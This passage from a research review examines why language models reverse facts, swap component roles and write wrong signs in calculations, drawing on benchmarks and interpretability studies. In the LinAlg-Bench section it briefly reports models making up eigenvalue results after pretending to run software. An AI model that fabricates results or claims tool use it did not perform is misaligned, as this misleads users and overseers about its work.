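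The two explanations are less opposed than they look, although some results don't agree. The *RECALL* experiment also used one token per entity, but its model failed where Wang and Sun's succeeded. Wang and Sun used six pairs of relations instead of one, and they reported the best test score from any saved version of their model over three million training steps. Either difference could have affected the results. Zhu and colleagues' proof doesn't settle the question, because their simple model keeps the token vectors fixed, while Wang and Sun's model learns them.

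*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. The researchers trained models to fill in hidden words, one of several methods that reduce the reversal curse. After this training, BERT-Large, an older model that reads in both directions, reversed 86% of unseen facts about invented celebrities, and Gemma 3 4B reversed 45%. Both scores fell to zero when the researchers never hid A in "A is B". A model apparently has to practise producing A, which fits the explanation based on order.

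Yet even the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately, since their hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe could not tell whether a step between hidden states led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. This fits the binding explanation, although the measurements covered few facts and a linear probe would miss a more complicated link. The simplest reading is that word order determines which direction a model learns, and that it has to learn the other direction separately because its binding is weak.

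Diffusion language models fill in hidden words in any order. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe the curse as much weaker in these models but not absent, which suggests that left-to-right prediction is not its only cause. They also point out that training a model to fill the gap in "__ is B" does not automatically teach it to fill the gap in "B is __". In their one-layer model, the support that B gives to the answer A is α × Y(A, B), where Y(A, B) measures how strongly B suggests A, regardless of B's position, and α measures how much weight the model gives that position when filling the gap. Training on one arrangement strengthens Y(A, B), which the other arrangement can also use.

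Experiments have given conflicting results on how well this works. A small diffusion model trained on the synthetic families performed almost equally well in both orders. *DiffER* (2026) reports that a diffusion model's performance collapsed on direct reversals, and attributes this partly to training data that gives facts in only one direction. If so, being able to predict words in any order doesn't fully make up for such data.

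### Is the training objective blind to direction?

Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, argues that next-token training has no built-in direction at all. Take a body of text D and a copy, T(D), with every string written backwards. For any model with parameters θ there is a matching model Ψ(θ) that does equally well on the backward copy:

loss(θ, D) = loss(Ψ(θ), T(D)).

The equation is exact only if the software that splits text into tokens treats both versions alike, which is approximately true for large bodies of text.

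This is compatible with the reversal curse because the equation compares two separate models, while the curse appears within one. A model trained on "A is B" learns to go from A to B. Its counterpart, trained on the backward copy, learns to go from B to A and has the opposite curse. Their losses can be equal because there are two ways to write the probability of the same pair:

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B).

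A model that has learned the factors on the left could in principle calculate P(A | B) by multiplying P(A) by P(B | A) and dividing by the sum of the same product over every possible A. Ordinary next-token prediction does not include this calculation.

Sahasrabudhe also suggests that an objective without a direction may fail to capture causal and temporal order. The argument is purely theoretical, and the equation doesn't support this suggestion. "Smoking causes cancer" is far more common in ordinary text than "cancer causes smoking", so a model that predicts the second has a higher loss on that text. A model can therefore learn which statements are common in forward text, even if a mirrored model could learn the mirrored statements equally well.

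### Failing to recall a fact and asserting its reverse

When a model with the reversal curse is asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it cannot retrieve his name. It may reply that it doesn't know, which is an omission, or give the wrong name, which is a fabrication if nothing supports it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) uses reverse questions about celebrities because they easily induce hallucinations. An inversion would be a claim such as "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's daughter". Berglund and colleagues scored only the names their models produced, so their results can't show how often models make this kind of claim.

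A prompt for a technical explanation usually names both of the things to be related. A question about whether insulin raises or lowers blood glucose names the hormone and the sugar, and the prompts in Fu's contract examples contained both parties and the terms. Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice results suggest that the reversal curse does little harm when the missing name appears in the prompt.

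Models also reverse facts well when the whole fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 three worked examples, then gave it a sentence about an invented celebrity and asked for the same fact in the other order. All four sizes of the model scored between 97% and 100%. This test is easy because the model only has to copy the other half of the sentence. Reversing a family relation is harder, since "father of" has to become "son of".

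Some older models fail to reverse a fact even when the prompt states it. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, GPT-2 small completed prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of" correctly only 6% of the time. After further training on 50,000 synthetic families, it scored 99%. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT-2, given a prompt saying that Michael's son is John, assigned a wrong name a higher probability than Michael as John's father. This error can't come from a failure to recall the fact from training, which shows that handling a stated relation is a separate skill from recall.

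The curse could still contribute to backwards explanations indirectly. Suppose textbooks nearly always name a certain drug before the enzyme it inhibits, and a user asks about the enzyme. The model may fail to recall the drug and leave it out. If the drug comes up for some other reason, the model has to choose between "inhibits" and "activates" in a sentence order it has rarely seen, and it may have little information to guide the choice. The test format in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* could help measure this. The model judges whether a complete statement, or the equivalent statement with the inverse relation, is true. Since both names are present, a difference between its answers to the two versions can't come from failing to recall a name.

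### Over-reversal

Models can also make the opposite mistake, over-reversal, which is treating a one-way relation as if it ran both ways. For example, a model might go from "every dog is a mammal" to "every mammal is a dog". Formally, it infers R(B, A) from R(A, B) when R is not symmetric. Unlike the reversal curse, over-reversal directly produces inversion errors.

A learner has to avoid both missing valid reversals and making invalid ones. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that sentences in natural language are rarely reversible, which makes the reversal curse less surprising. Even "night and day" and "day and night" differ, since the first suggests contrast and the second relentless activity. Zhu and colleagues point out that a training objective that treated both orders alike might remove the curse, but could also lead a model to infer "tall is John" from "John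 is tall".

Logic puzzles provide the clearest examples of over-reversal. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a question about whether an animal must be a dog, given that it is a mammal and all dogs are mammals. The correct answer is no. Inferring "if not P then not Q" from "if P then Q" is a less obvious version of the same mistake, because the conclusion is logically equivalent to "if Q then P".

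*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples of models accepting this second kind of argument. In one, the premise is that anyone who wants to drive must have a licence, and the conclusion is that a person who doesn't want to drive need not have one. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B called the argument valid. GPT-4o rejected it but accepted a similar one about a window shopper. Models may accept the licence argument because its conclusion sounds true in everyday life. These are selected examples of errors, so they don't show how often models make them.

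Newer reasoning models can catch the mistake. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) reproduces a model's reasoning about such an argument. The premise was that no cousin of Chris is a son of Kermit, and the conclusion was that everyone who is not a son of Kermit is a cousin of Chris. The model identified the conclusion as the converse of the premise, gave the example that all dogs are mammals but not all mammals are dogs, and rejected the argument. This one example doesn't show how often models catch the mistake.

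The direct evidence on relations between things is older. *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2025) reports work completed in 2023. Yuan and Vlachos built sentence pairs by swapping the two names in a sentence, and the model had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first or contradicted it. For example, "country A borders country B" stays true when swapped, but "the station is part of the railway network" becomes false. Guessing would score 50%. RoBERTa-Large, a model from 2019, scored 48.3%, and a version further trained to judge sentence pairs scored 51.2%.

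A score near 50% on a balanced test doesn't show which mistake a model makes, because a model that always accepts the swap would score about the same as one that always rejects it. Yuan and Vlachos raised accuracy to 100% with as few as 48 training examples, but the dataset has only 14 relations, and a model can pass by learning which of them are symmetric. They don't consider the problem solved.

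Models' representations of words also carry weak information about direction. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) examines how well the positions of words in a model's internal space reflect relations between them. The models captured one-way relations such as "kind of" and "part of" moderately well, but captured their direction poorly. On a scale where negative scores are worse than chance, the best score for direction was 0.18, by a LLaMA model on "kind of". The same model scored 0.07 on "part of". A model may therefore represent the fact that a wheel and a car are related more clearly than it represents which one contains the other. Models use more than the positions of single words to answer questions, though, so these low scores don't mean that their answers are equally poor.

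To detect over-reversal, a test has to include the false version as well as the true one. *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* (2023) gives credit for a one-way relation only if the model gets R(A, B) right and does not also accept R(B, A). A model that accepts both statements scores zero, and so does one that rejects both. Counting those two outcomes separately would show whether a model over-reverses or has not learned the fact.

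## Why do models swap which part does what?

A model can swap the functions of two components even when its prompt states both correctly. The best-supported explanation is that the model retrieves the wrong function from the prompt. It links each function to its component internally, and if a link is indistinct or the model doesn't use it, the model returns another component's function. Most of the evidence comes from short artificial texts and open models. The reversal curse can't explain these swaps, because the model doesn't have to recall anything from training.

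### Redefined relations

*An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces ConvRe, a test in which the prompt gives a familiar relation its inverse meaning. For example, the model is told that "(x, has part, y)" means that y has a part called x, then asked what the "?" stands for in "(?, has part, hilt)". The right answer is a part of the hilt. The wrong option, something that has a hilt, would be right under the usual meaning.

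ConvRe contains 1,240 facts under 17 relations. The 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 98.7% when the relations had their usual meanings and 22.7% when the meanings were inverted. Guessing would score 50%. Its score fell to 16.4% when the wrong option repeated the wording of the definition. With inverted meanings, GPT-4 therefore mostly gave the answer that would have been correct under the usual meaning.

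Larger models were often more prone to this. On the reverse task, which goes from a sentence to the formal notation, the largest Flan-T5 model scored 97.8% with the usual meanings and 4.8% with the inverted ones. The smallest scored about 50% on both.

Replacing "has part" with the neutral name "relation R" raised GPT-4's score on inverted relations to 56%, so the familiar wording explains only part of the failure. GPT-4 may also have treated whatever came first in the brackets as the subject, and renaming the relation would not change that. Three worked examples alone left its score at about 23%. Adding a hint and step-by-step reasoning to the examples raised it to 93%, but with the same help GPT-4 scored only 53% on the reverse task.

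Technical conventions vary. An arrow from A to B in a software diagram can mean that A depends on B or that B depends on A. A model that assumes the wrong convention reverses every dependency when it explains the diagram.

### One sentence, two questions

Efeoglu and Paschke kept the ordinary meanings of relations, so their 2026 benchmark is closer to normal use. Each sentence states a relation between two entities, called the head and the tail. They asked five small models to name the relation from head to tail and, in a separate prompt, from tail to head. The benchmark uses 27 relation labels. Each question offers the correct label, its inverse and an unrelated label, in shuffled order.

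The results are macro-F1 scores, which give rare labels the same weight as common ones. For each label, precision P is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall R is the share of the label's true cases that the model finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A label with 80% precision and 40% recall has an F1 of 53%. Macro-F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores.

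The table shows results for two of the models on FewRel, one of the benchmark's two sources of sentences. In the masked version, "XXX" and "YYY" replace the names. In the synthetic version, a program replaces the names it recognises with invented ones.

| Model and names | Head to tail, no definitions | Tail to head, no definitions | Head to tail, definitions | Tail to head, definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
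| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 24.7% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, masked | 20.7% | 63.7% | 34.6% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 0.9% | 2.7% | 24.9% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, synthetic | 1.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, masked | 1.5% | 6.5% | 13.1% | 53.4% |

Without definitions, Llama's gap between the two directions was about as large with masked names as with the originals, so the gap doesn't depend on knowing who the people are. A fixed preference for certain labels could produce such a gap. A model that always chose "father" over "child" would be right every time in one direction and wrong every time in the other. Definitions nearly closed Llama's gap on the original names, but mostly by evening out the errors, since the average score across the two directions rose only from 46% to 49%.

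On TekGen, the other source of sentences, the five models' average scores were about equal in the two directions. But for a given model and pair of relations, the two scores differed by 43 points on average. These differences cancelled out because some pairs scored higher in one direction and some in the other, which again fits a preference for particular labels.

A preference for one letter can't explain Qwen2.5-7B's scores near zero, because a model that always answered "A" would be right about a third of the time. The model might have chosen the inverse nearly every time, or it might have given answers that the scoring program couldn't match to any option. A problem with the answer format is more likely, because a consistent misreading of direction should not depend so heavily on the names used. With definitions, the model's tail-to-head score was 69.6% with the original names and 53.4%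 with masked ones, but only 14.4% with invented ones. Counting how often each model chose each option would settle the question, but until that is done, the lowest scores are poor evidence of confusion about direction.

### Who did what to whom

Researchers can study roles through hidden states, without multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared each of 94 sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", with two others: one with the same roles but different grammar ("the author was saved by the lawyer"), and one with the same grammar but the roles reversed ("the author saved the lawyer").

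In all four models (BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B), the hidden state for the original sentence was closer to the one for the sentence with reversed roles than to the one for the sentence with the same roles. When 117 people rated the similarity of such pairs, they put the sentence with the same roles closer. The models are all old and small, and none had training beyond word prediction. Still, the result suggests that any automatic checker that compares sentences by overall similarity could miss reversed roles.

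If only a few of the numbers in a hidden state carry role information, a measure of overall similarity could miss it. Denning and colleagues therefore trained linear classifiers to tell whether two sentences had the same or reversed roles, using 1,200 sentences in 12 grammatical forms, such as "it was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

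They found much clearer information about roles in attention heads, the components that determine how much each token position draws on the others. The best head in BERT distinguished same from reversed roles with 79% accuracy. In most of the grammatical forms, it gave more weight at the verb to the one who acts than to the one acted on. A model can therefore contain information about roles that has little influence on its overall representation of a sentence. The researchers tested heads only in BERT, because their method needs a model that reads in both directions. They did not test whether the heads affect what a model writes.

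### How a model links a part to its function

If a text describes several components, a model has to track which function belongs to which component, a task researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models use binding IDs, internal markers that each component shares with its function. In "The evaporator absorbs heat. The condenser releases heat", the hidden states for "evaporator" and "absorbs" would both carry marker 0, and those for "condenser" and "releases" marker 1. To say what the condenser does, the model would find the function with marker 1. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the positions of two attributes' hidden states, the model kept the original pairs because the markers moved with the hidden states.

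If this account is right, changing a marker should make a model return the other component's function. Oh and Demberg (2026) tested this in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* with prompts about boxes. In one prompt, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock, and the model has to follow an instruction to swap the two items and then answer what is in Box R.

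An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position and draws most on the positions that match best. In Gemma 2 9B, shifting the query in a small group of heads from one binding ID to another moved the heads' strongest attention to the other ID in 47% of cases, compared with 6% after a random shift of the same size. The odds of the model giving the other object rather than the original answer rose about 70-fold. Shifting the keys by the same amount largely cancelled the effect, as expected if the heads match one binding ID against another. In two Llama models, shifting the query did little but shifting the keys worked, so the details vary between model families.

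The same experiments suggest that these models keep the original pairs after reading the instruction to swap, and apply the swap only when they are asked a question. Gemma 2 9B answered all of the box questions correctly, while Llama 3.2 3B scored 71%. A manual for a heat pump might describe how the unit cools a house, then add that the indoor and outdoor coils exchange roles in winter. A model that fails to apply this change when asked about winter would describe the summer arrangement, giving each coil the other's role.

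### Three ways to find the answer

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that models combine three mechanisms to retrieve a linked item. The positional mechanism finds the position of the pair the question is about, such as second, and takes the answer from that pair. The lexical mechanism looks for the item linked to the name in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

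Their main experiment shows how each signal can lead a model to someone else's item. The researchers tell a model that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, then ask what Tim loves. At a layer just before the model retrieves the answer, they replace its final hidden state with one from a second prompt, in which Ann comes second, loves pie and is the person asked about. If the model relies on position, it answers "jam", the second item in the first prompt. If it relies on the name, it answers "ale", which belongs to Ann in the first prompt. If it relies on the pointer, it answers "pie".

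The researchers tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In lists of 20 groups, position was reliable near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers after the replacement, and many of the other answers came from nearby groups.

They summarised the combination in a formula that gives each group i a score:

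score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex × [i = l] + w_ref × [i = r].

N is a bell curve centred on p, the group that the positional signal indicates, and its width σ is greatest for groups in the middle. The lexical and reflexive signals indicate groups l and r, and each bracket is 1 if i is that group and 0 otherwise. The weights w set how much each signal counts. The fitted formula scored about 0.95 for how closely it matched Gemma 2 2B's predictions, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely.

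The order of the words in each group also matters. When the answer comes after the words the question mentions in the original sentence, as with "What does the condenser do?", models support position mainly with the lexical signal. When it comes before them, as with "Which part releases heat?", models mainly use the reflexive signal, because an autoregressive model can't copy a later word back to an earlier position. A model might therefore answer one question correctly and the other wrongly about the same sentence.

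### How a blurred position can swap two functions

Suppose a long description of a cooling plant covers 20 components. The ninth is the evaporator, which absorbs heat, and the tenth is the condenser, which releases it. A user asks what the condenser does. The lexical and positional signals both indicate group 10, so l = p = 10.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, w_pos is 5, the reflexive signal is left out, and the only two functions are "releases heat" and "absorbs heat". If the positional signal is sharp, with σ = 0.5, it gives the condenser's own function a score of 3.99 and the evaporator's 0.54. The difference of 3.45 makes the correct function about 31 times as likely as the other (e^3.45). If the signal is blurred, with σ = 3, the scores are 0.66 and 0.63, so position barely separates the two and the outcome depends on the lexical signal.

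| Positional signal | Lexical weight | Releases heat (correct) | Absorbs heat (swapped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0 | 97% | 3% |
| Blurred | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Blurred | 0.5 | 63% | 37% |
| Blurred | 0 | 51% | 49% |

In the last row, almost any other influence could determine the model's choice, such as which function the text mentioned most recently. Once the model has written that the condenser absorbs heat, the natural continuation is that the evaporator releases it, which completes the swap.

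The claim that this happens in long explanations is an inference. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical signal weakened and position became almost useless for the first half of the list, except for the first group. But the filler contained nothing the model had to track. A real explanation names the same part many times, uses pronouns and spreads one function over several sentences. The model may also have learned in training what a condenser does, which could prevent the error.

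One could test the inference by giving a model the same long description with the components in different orders. If blurred position causes swaps, they should be most common among components in the middle of the description, and the wrong function should usually belong to a neighbouring component. Invented component names would prevent the model from relying on what it learned in training.

### Is the right link missing or unused?

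*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) examined 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt paired eight names with eight actions at random, so a model couldn't know the pairs from training. The prompt then added 64 random tokens and asked for the action that went with one name. Two models made too few errors to analyse, and one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, was right 98% of the time.

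For the other 14, the researchers trained linear probes to read the correct action from the hidden state. When a model answered wrongly, its probe was right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing at random among the eight actions. The correct link was therefore sometimes present but unused. In most errors, though, the probe failed too, either because the link was missing or because a linear probe couldn't read it.

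They then tried to correct the model's answers. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, they pushed the hidden state away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. This didn't use the correct answers, and it raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models. Pushing in a random direction corrected far fewer errors. However, the method also made between 3% and 36% of the right answers wrong, depending on the model.

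Repeating the relevant fact can help too. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studied longer prompts in which models often chose a recent candidate over the correct one. When Qwen2.5-3B made this error, a linear probe found the correct value 74% of the time, against 2% by chance. In one test with a long gap between the fact and the question, restating the correct pair just before the question raised correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The researchers knew which pair to restate. A user with a reliable source could do the same by copying the relevant sentence next to the question.

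### Training on fixed roles

Many technical terms nearly always appear in one role. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) suggests that this regularity can keep a model from learning to track roles. Li and Webb trained small models from scratch to complete patterns. After an example such as "cat dog dog", the model should complete "sun moon" with "moon", because the third item repeats the second.

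In some training sets, each word appeared in only one of the two roles. Models trained this way with a 100-word vocabulary did well on familiar cases but failed when the researchers reversed the words' roles. With 10,000 words, models passed the reversed test no matter how fixed the roles had been in training.

Li and Webb also trained models to match names with attributes. When the words in training could fill either role, swapping the binding IDs always made the model return the other attribute. When every word had a fixed role, this happened only 44% of the time, which suggests that these models relied less on binding IDs. Large language models learn from far more varied text, so the result may not carry over directly. It is still a reason to test them on cases where familiar parts switch roles, as the coils of a heat pump do.

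### Sentences that defeat large models

Models can also fail on very short texts, such as "The controller sends and the sensor receives commands. The sensor sends and the controller receives readings." Here "commands" is both what the controller sends and what the sensor receives. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested models on sentences of this form, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", each followed by a second sentence with the roles reversed and a different object. The models had to name the right object without reasoning first.

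Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, also made many errors. Even 75% is weak, because a model can reach it by keeping one of the two statements for each object and guessing the other. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently.

Most models were nearly perfect when each statement had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the two statements end on different names. So the difficulty seems to come from having to store two links at the same word.

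Experiments on Qwen3-32B's hidden states suggest why models make these swaps. In a list such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the hidden states for Bob's sentence also contain information about Alice, in a separate form. When Bogdan and Lindsey replaced this information, the model changed its answer to "Who came after Alice?" but not its answer about who was tall, although a probe could read Alice's trait from the same hidden states. The model could use the information to relate two neighbours in the list but not to look up a fact about one of them.

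The simplest precaution for users is to give each component its own sentence. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in this test and probably make this particular mistake less often. But success on short sentences doesn't rule out role swaps in longer reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to one of the two best models in the test, still made the role swap that Fu reported, putting all the risk on the wrong party to a contract.

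## Why does a correct calculation come out with the wrong sign?

A language model can get every number in a calculation right and still write a minus where a plus belongs. In five open models, the choice between the two signs mostly becomes visible in the last quarter of the layers, and some of those layers favour minus whichever sign is correct. But the same layers also produce the sign in correct solutions, so this finding explains how a model produces a sign better than it explains why the sign is wrong.

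### Where the signs come from

A determinant is a single number computed from a square grid of numbers, or matrix. One method goes along the top row and multiplies each entry by the determinant of the smaller matrix that remains after deleting that entry's row and column. It then combines the results with alternating signs. For a 4×4 matrix,

det A = Σ (−1)^(1+j) × a₁ⱼ × M₁ⱼ, summed over j = 1 to 4.

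Here a₁ⱼ is the entry in column j of the top row and M₁ⱼ is the smaller determinant. The factor (−1)^(1+j) is +1 for odd columns and −1 for even ones. The sign depends only on the column, so a model has to keep track of which column it is on.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, the main study of these errors, traces one made by Qwen-2.5-72B. The model had the right size for every term but put a minus before the third one, where the pattern requires a plus. That term should have contributed −120 and contributed +120 instead:

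Correct: 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83

Qwen's answer: 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323

Integration by parts, a standard technique in calculus, has a minus built into its formula:

∫ u dv = uv − ∫ v du.

To integrate x cos x, take u = x and dv = cos x dx, which gives du = dx and v = sin x. Then

∫ x cos x dx = x sin x − ∫ sin x dx = x sin x − (−cos x) + C = x sin x + cos x + C.

Integrating x cos x by parts gives x sin x − ∫ sin x dx. The integral of sin x is −cos x, so the two minus signs cancel and the result is x sin x + cos x. A model that drops either minus sign gets x sin x − cos x, which evaluates to +2 between 0 and π instead of −2.

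### How often determinants fail this way

*LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq, 2026) tested ten models without tools on 660 linear algebra problems, using matrices of three sizes. The models got 1,156 of the 6,600 answers wrong. A Gemini model looked for the first mistake in each wrong answer and labelled it a sign error only if the value had the right magnitude and the wrong sign. The whole sorting procedure agreed with the researchers' own labels on 92.6% of 593 responses.

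The determinant problems show a clear pattern.

| Matrix size | Wrong answers out of 500 | Sign errors | Fabricated or abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 4×4 | 101 | 84 | 0 |
| 5×5 | 265 | 80 or 91 | 72 |

The paper gives two different counts of sign errors for 5×5 determinants. At the middle size, sign errors caused 83% of the failures and made about 17% of all answers wrong, while no model fabricated anything. Models fabricated results only on harder problems, most often on 5×5 eigenvalue problems, which require computing a determinant and then finding the roots of a polynomial. In 205 of 300 answers to these, the models set up the problem, commented on its complexity and then made up a result, typically after pretending to run software.

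Over all nine kinds of problem, sign errors made up 33.0% of failures on 3×3 matrices, 31.2% on 4×4 and 17.2% on 5×5. From 4×4 to 5×5, the number of sign errors hardly changed, from 123 to 114, but fabricated and abandoned answers rose from 107 to 312, so the smaller share doesn't mean that models handled signs better.

The main source of sign errors also changed with matrix size. On 3×3 matrices, three quarters of the sign errors came from multiplying negative numbers, and only one of the 33 came from misapplying the alternating pattern of plus and minus signs. On 4×4 matrices, misapplying that pattern caused 61% of the sign errors. GPT-4o, for example, began one 5×5 expansion with plus, minus, minus, plus, and then repeated the mistake in the smaller determinants.

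Stronger models rarely made these errors. The four weakest models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 221 of the 270 errors. GPT-5.2 made three in 660 problems, and OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every determinant right. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than all of these, so they probably make few sign errors on matrices this small. Physics benchmarks show that models still get signs wrong in longer derivations.

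### Reading the sign layer by layer

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (November 2026), the same three researchers examined the internals of five open models: Phi-4, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The benchmark had produced too few sign errors to study, so they generated 11,675 new 4×4 determinants and 6,470 integrals and collected solutions whose only mistake was a sign.

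For each solution, the researchers fed the model its own text up to the token just before the sign. They then used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state after each layer into logits as if it were the final one. At each layer, they subtracted the other sign's logit from the written sign's logit. This difference, the lead, measures how strongly the hidden state favours the written sign. They analysed only cases with a final lead of at least 2 logits, which makes the written sign at least seven times as likely as the other.

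The traced Qwen error shows why a single early reading can mislead. Minus led by 4.82 logits before the first layer. The token just before the sign was a closing bracket in the typesetting code, and Qwen's stored numbers for that token favor minus regardless of the problem. Plus went ahead in the middle layers, and minus regained the lead permanently only in the last 5% of the layers. Agarwal and colleagues had suspected in *LinAlg-Bench* that sign errors come from how models split text into tokens. The trace shows such an effect, but it also shows that later layers erase it.

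The wrong sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 72 to 97% of determinant errors and 70 to 100% of integration errors, depending on the model. Only 26 of the 703 determinant errors had an earlier lead that lasted. Correct signs appeared just as late, except in Gemma's determinants, where only 36% did. Even on simple subtraction problems, which the models nearly always got right, the sign was always settled at the very end in four of the five models.

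The error could still have been made in an earlier layer and carried forward. The researchers take this result as evidence against an earlier error, since they would expect to see one in the middle layers. Their conclusion is too strong because the logit lens detects information only once it has taken the form of a preference between output tokens. A model could represent the wrong column in some other form from an early layer onward, and the lens would not detect it until a late layer turned it into a sign.

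### Layers that push toward minus

The models wrongly wrote a minus 1,037 times and a plus 491 times. Phi-4 and Mistral wrote a minus in almost nine out of ten of their errors, but Gemma wrote more wrong pluses than wrong minuses. These counts are not error rates, because the researchers didn't adjust them for how often each sign was correct.

To find out which layers contribute to the choice of sign, the paper measured how much each layer's output adds to the lead. A few late layers stood out in most models. Some, which the paper calls stamps, pushed toward minus regardless of which sign the model wrote, while others, called amplifiers, added to whichever sign the model went on to write.

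Qwen has the clearest examples of layers that push toward the same sign whichever sign the model writes. In determinant errors where it wrote a minus, layer 75 added 1.74 logits toward minus. In errors where it wrote a plus, the same layer still added 0.72 logits toward minus, which roughly doubles the odds of a minus. Layer 77 pushes back toward plus and often restores it. Llama's layer 79 instead strengthens whichever sign the model writes, adding about 3 logits to a plus and about 1 to a minus.

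The researchers suggest that models have a fixed preference for minus but none for plus because mathematical writing uses "−67" for a negative result but rarely "+67" for a positive one. They haven't counted signs in any training text, but they did find that one of Qwen's stamp layers already pushed toward minus before chat training, and that chat training strengthened the push. The preference therefore probably comes from the text used before chat training, at least in Qwen.

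These layers mostly act the same way in correct solutions. Qwen's layer 75 still pushes toward minus, and Llama's layer 79 amplifies the correct sign. Gemma's layer 58 is an exception, since it acts as a stamp in determinant errors but as an amplifier in correct determinants. A stamp therefore helps when the right answer is minus, and causes errors when the right answer is plus and nothing opposes it strongly enough.

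### What happens when researchers remove the push

To test whether these layers really affect the sign, the researchers changed their outputs. They took the direction that separates minus from plus in the model's last step, scaled it to length 1 and called it d. They then changed a layer's output h at the token before the sign:

h′ = h − α (h · d) d.

The product h · d measures how far the output points toward minus. If it is 2, then α = 1 reduces it to 0, which removes the layer's preference. The highest setting, α = 3, turns it into −4, which reverses the preference and pushes toward plus.

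On integration problems that the researchers had kept aside for testing, the edit changed the sign in 13 of the 14 errors where Llama had written a minus, the highest rate of any model and task. The rate for Llama on determinants was 35%. As a control, the researchers subtracted a random direction of the same size, which changed the sign in one of 923 cases across all models and both tasks. Of the 29 predictions they had fixed in advance, 23 held.

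The same edit did serious damage to correct answers. The table gives the results for determinants at α = 3.

| Model | Minus signs changed in wrong solutions | Minus signs changed in correct solutions | Plus signs changed in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 of 121 | 131 of 138 | 0 of 72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 33 of 84 | 74 of 126 | 6 of 62 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 62 of 185 | 92 of 147 | 42 of 53 |
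| Qwen-2.5-72B | 11 of 39 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 29 |
| Phi-4 | 6 of 173 | 2 of 176 | 1 of 23 |

With the edit, Llama lost nearly every correct minus sign. Nine of its 42 changes in wrong solutions also turned a right sign into a wrong one. Since Llama solved 81% of the determinants correctly without the edit, applying it to every solution would do far more harm than good. The edit worked best for Qwen on integrals, where it corrected 13 of 35 errors and preserved all 50 of the correct minus signs it was tested on.

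The edit does not distinguish a wrong minus sign from a correct one because the researchers built its direction from the difference between the two output tokens, which contains no information about which sign the problem requires. The tests also scored only the next token. When the researchers let models continue writing after a strong edit, the solutions often ended without a readable final answer, so changing the sign does not necessarily correct the solution.

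The edits that worked in other models were far too weak to have much effect on Phi-4, even though its sign appeared late in almost every case. On determinants, its wrong signs had a median lead of 17.8 logits over the right ones, which makes the wrong sign about 50 million times as likely. The push toward the wrong sign was also spread over about 15 layers, and cancelling the contributions of all 15 reduced the average lead by only 1.34 logits. Much stronger edits did change some of Phi-4's signs, so the direction does matter in this model. The paper takes its title from this result, since finding where a model writes a sign doesn't guarantee that one can change it there.

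### Accumulated noise or competing components?

Largely the same late-stage mechanisms in the model produce both correct and incorrect signs, so something else must explain why a particular sign is wrong. Two general accounts of computational slips suggest possible causes.

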